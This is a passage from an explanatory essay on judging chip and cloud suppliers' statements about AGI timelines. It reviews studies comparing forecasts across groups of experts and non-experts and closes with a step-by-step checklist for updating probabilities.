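It is hard to tell whether a supplier's statement could lose the company money. A simple test is to ask what would happen to its income if everyone believed the statement.

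Huang's remark that AGI milestones are "kind of senseless" fails the test, even though it sounds contrary to Nvidia's interest. PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and technology, reported that he also said on the same call that open-source models pose no threat to Nvidia because nearly all of them run on its hardware, and that laboratories designing their own chips would remain customers. If every listener believed all three claims, Nvidia's orders would hold up very well.

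Jensen Huang put the odds that AI agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent," which limited his claim that AGI had been achieved. But this is a doubtful example of a supplier speaking against its own interest. Shareholders like to hear that nobody can copy the company they own, so he gave up very little by saying it.

A cloud company that plays down AGI may have reasons that a chip company lacks. It may want to reassure buyers, since a bank that expects AGI in two years might put off a five-year contract for software that AGI could replace. It may also be protecting a contract, as Microsoft may have been while its agreement with OpenAI contained the AGI clause. Suppose such a company would call AGI "far" or "meaningless" 60% of the time if AGI were near and 70% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance that AGI was near should lower that only to 27% after hearing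 the company's claim.

None of the statements by Huang or Nadella covered here clearly passes the test. A chip executive's statement would pass if, for example, he told analysts that customers were disappointed by their latest training runs and that orders would fall as a result. Even then, a listener should check the timing, since managers sometimes talk down expectations shortly before reporting results that beat them.

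Actions that cost a company money are usually better evidence than its statements. A cloud company that gives up data-centre sites loses the chance to rent them out if demand soars. Microsoft has given up sites, although Nadella gave reasons unrelated to AGI.

### Do forecasts depend on the forecaster's group?

Replacing the invented percentages with measured ones would help. Researchers have compared forecasts by different groups since at least 2012, but the early work is less reliable than its reputation suggests.

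Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, and they compared the 62 labelled "expert" with the 33 labelled "non-expert". Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts in this field were indistinguishable from non-experts.

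Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, explained that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how somebody reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one option. As a result, several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but people still cite the original finding, and it may come up in arguments about whether to trust chip executives.

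Predictions in the same collection differed clearly depending on what the people making them worked on. For each group, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median year in which people predicting after 2000 thought human-level AI would become more likely than not. Armstrong separately calculated how many of each group's predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and how many more than 75 years ahead. The two calculations don't use exactly the same predictions.

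| Group | Median year | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* counts only 13 statements by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, six by futurists and six by everyone else. In a group of six, adding or removing one statement can move the median by decades.

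When judging suppliers' forecasts, the reason for the gaps between different groups' forecasts matters more than the size of the gaps. People who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to work on it, so a field's experts may expect early success even if their knowledge would justify a later date. AI Impacts thought this selection effect could make AGI researchers' forecasts about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. But the AGI researchers might have known more, or might have underestimated how long their own projects would take. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* compared the patterns that each explanation would produce and found them too similar to tell apart.

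The people who run AI suppliers were probably also selected for optimism about AI. Someone who doubted AI in 2012 was unlikely to stake a chip company on it, and those who made that bet and won now run very large companies. They can be completely sincere and still tend to predict AGI too early, so a reader who considers only their sales motive would miss this bias.

Public statements also seem to give earlier dates for AGI than survey answers do. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimated the difference at less than a decade, based on evidence available in 2015, and still judged expert predictions "potentially fairly informative" when taken together.

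Later studies have larger samples and better questions:

- Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), polled participants in two sets of conferences, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and a group of 100 leading names in AI. They defined the groups by meeting, membership and standing, so a chip company's employee could have been in any of them.
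- Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The researchers checked whether some groups were likelier to respond than others and found similar rates for most. They chose people for having published at leading AI conferences and journals, not by employer.
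- Field and colleagues did look at employers. Their 25 interviewees included 11 current or former researchers at frontier laboratories and nine academics, and the academics were more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. They had invited 182 people, and 10 of the 25 came through personal contacts or referrals, so this is a guide to arguments and not a measurement.
- Murphy and colleagues surveyed 339 experts, of whom 76 worked in the AI industry, 76 were computer scientists, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. Differences between the four groups were small and seldom statistically significant.

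The last result, that industry staff answer much like professors, is the best evidence against a simple rule that people who work in AI exaggerate. But the same panel expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The heads may differ from industry staff because of their role, or because they were speaking in public while the panel was filling in a survey that pays for accuracy.

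The panel is often quoted as giving a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, but that figure needs careful interpretation. In the online post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, titotal objected that the question asked what the average panellist would say in 2030, and that many respondents probably answered a simpler question about AI itself. The panel's organisers changed the wording in their document but said their main findings stood.

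None of these studies gives separate results for chip and cloud suppliers. The panel comes closest because it includes people from Nvidia, but Murphy and colleagues put them in the industry group with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Only 20 panelists came from the five companies combined.

People without a stake can be wrong too. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath test by 2030, a mark that GPT-6 Astra has already passed on the hardest tier. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Someone who relied on the panel alone, rather than on suppliers, would have underestimated the pace of progress.

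### Data that would settle it

The most direct test would be to ask supplier staff, developer staff and academics the same question in the same month, with the same definition of AGI, and to reward them for accuracy on related questions that resolve within a year. The groups would have to be much larger than the panel's. If half of supplier staff and 35% of academics expected AGI by 2035, a researcher would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level.

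Such a survey would show whether suppliers differ but not why. Following individuals over time would help more. If someone predicts an earlier date after leaving a university for a chip company, selection can't be the whole explanation, although they may have learned something in the new job. Comparing executives' sealed private forecasts with their speeches would isolate the effect of speaking in public.

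Researchers could also use existing records to estimate the likelihood ratio for supplier executives' claims that AGI is near. They could choose their sources in advance, then compare how often executives made such claims in quarters when scores on independent tests rose quickly and in quarters when scores hardly moved. If the rates were about equal, the claims would provide almost no information about progress.

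### A checklist

These steps take perhaps half an hour, and the order matters because later steps depend on earlier answers.

1. Write down the claim, with its definition of AGI and its date. If it is only about sales, check it against orders and accounts, and skip the rest.
2. Write down your own probability before reading the speaker's reasons.
3. Find out who said it first. If the speaker is repeating somebody else, judge the original claim.
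4. List what the speaker could know that outsiders don't, and cross out everything that bears only on demand.
5. Estimate how often this speaker would say this if it were true, and how often if it were false. Past statements help, especially ones made when AI was much weaker.
6. If the statement seems to hurt the speaker, imagine that everyone believes it and follow the money. Check for contracts that pay out or lapse on AGI.
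7. Update your probability, using a high and a low guess for step 5.
8. Look for direct tests of the claim, and give them more weight than anything the speaker said.
9. Save the result with a date on which to check it.

Step 7 keeps the result from looking more precise than its inputs. In the first example, a listener who can't decide whether the supplier would say "near" 70% or 85% of the time when AGI wasn't near should report a range of 31% to 36%.

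Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging a non-expert's prediction as if it came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett, which is a useful exercise for step 8. Huang's Stanford forecast loses much less credibility under this test than his September post does. The exercise undervalues forecasts of chip orders, which are useful mostly because of who makes them.

### Common mistakes

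People often discount a supplier's forecast twice because the speaker is selling something. They lower the likelihood ratio and then also cut the final answer. The motive belongs only in step 5.

Another easy mistake is to count one person's repeated claims as independent evidence. Huang made four declarations in 2026, but he had the same interests and much the same knowledge each time, so they weren't independent. Treating them as if they were, with the ratio used above, would raise a listener's probability from 30% to 54%.

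Some listeners wrongly trust a supplier whenever it denies that AGI is near. "Even the chip companies say it's hype" is persuasive only if the denial was against the company's interests.

Comparing dates without comparing definitions can cause a larger error than any bias discussed here. According to Sarma and colleagues, the researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.
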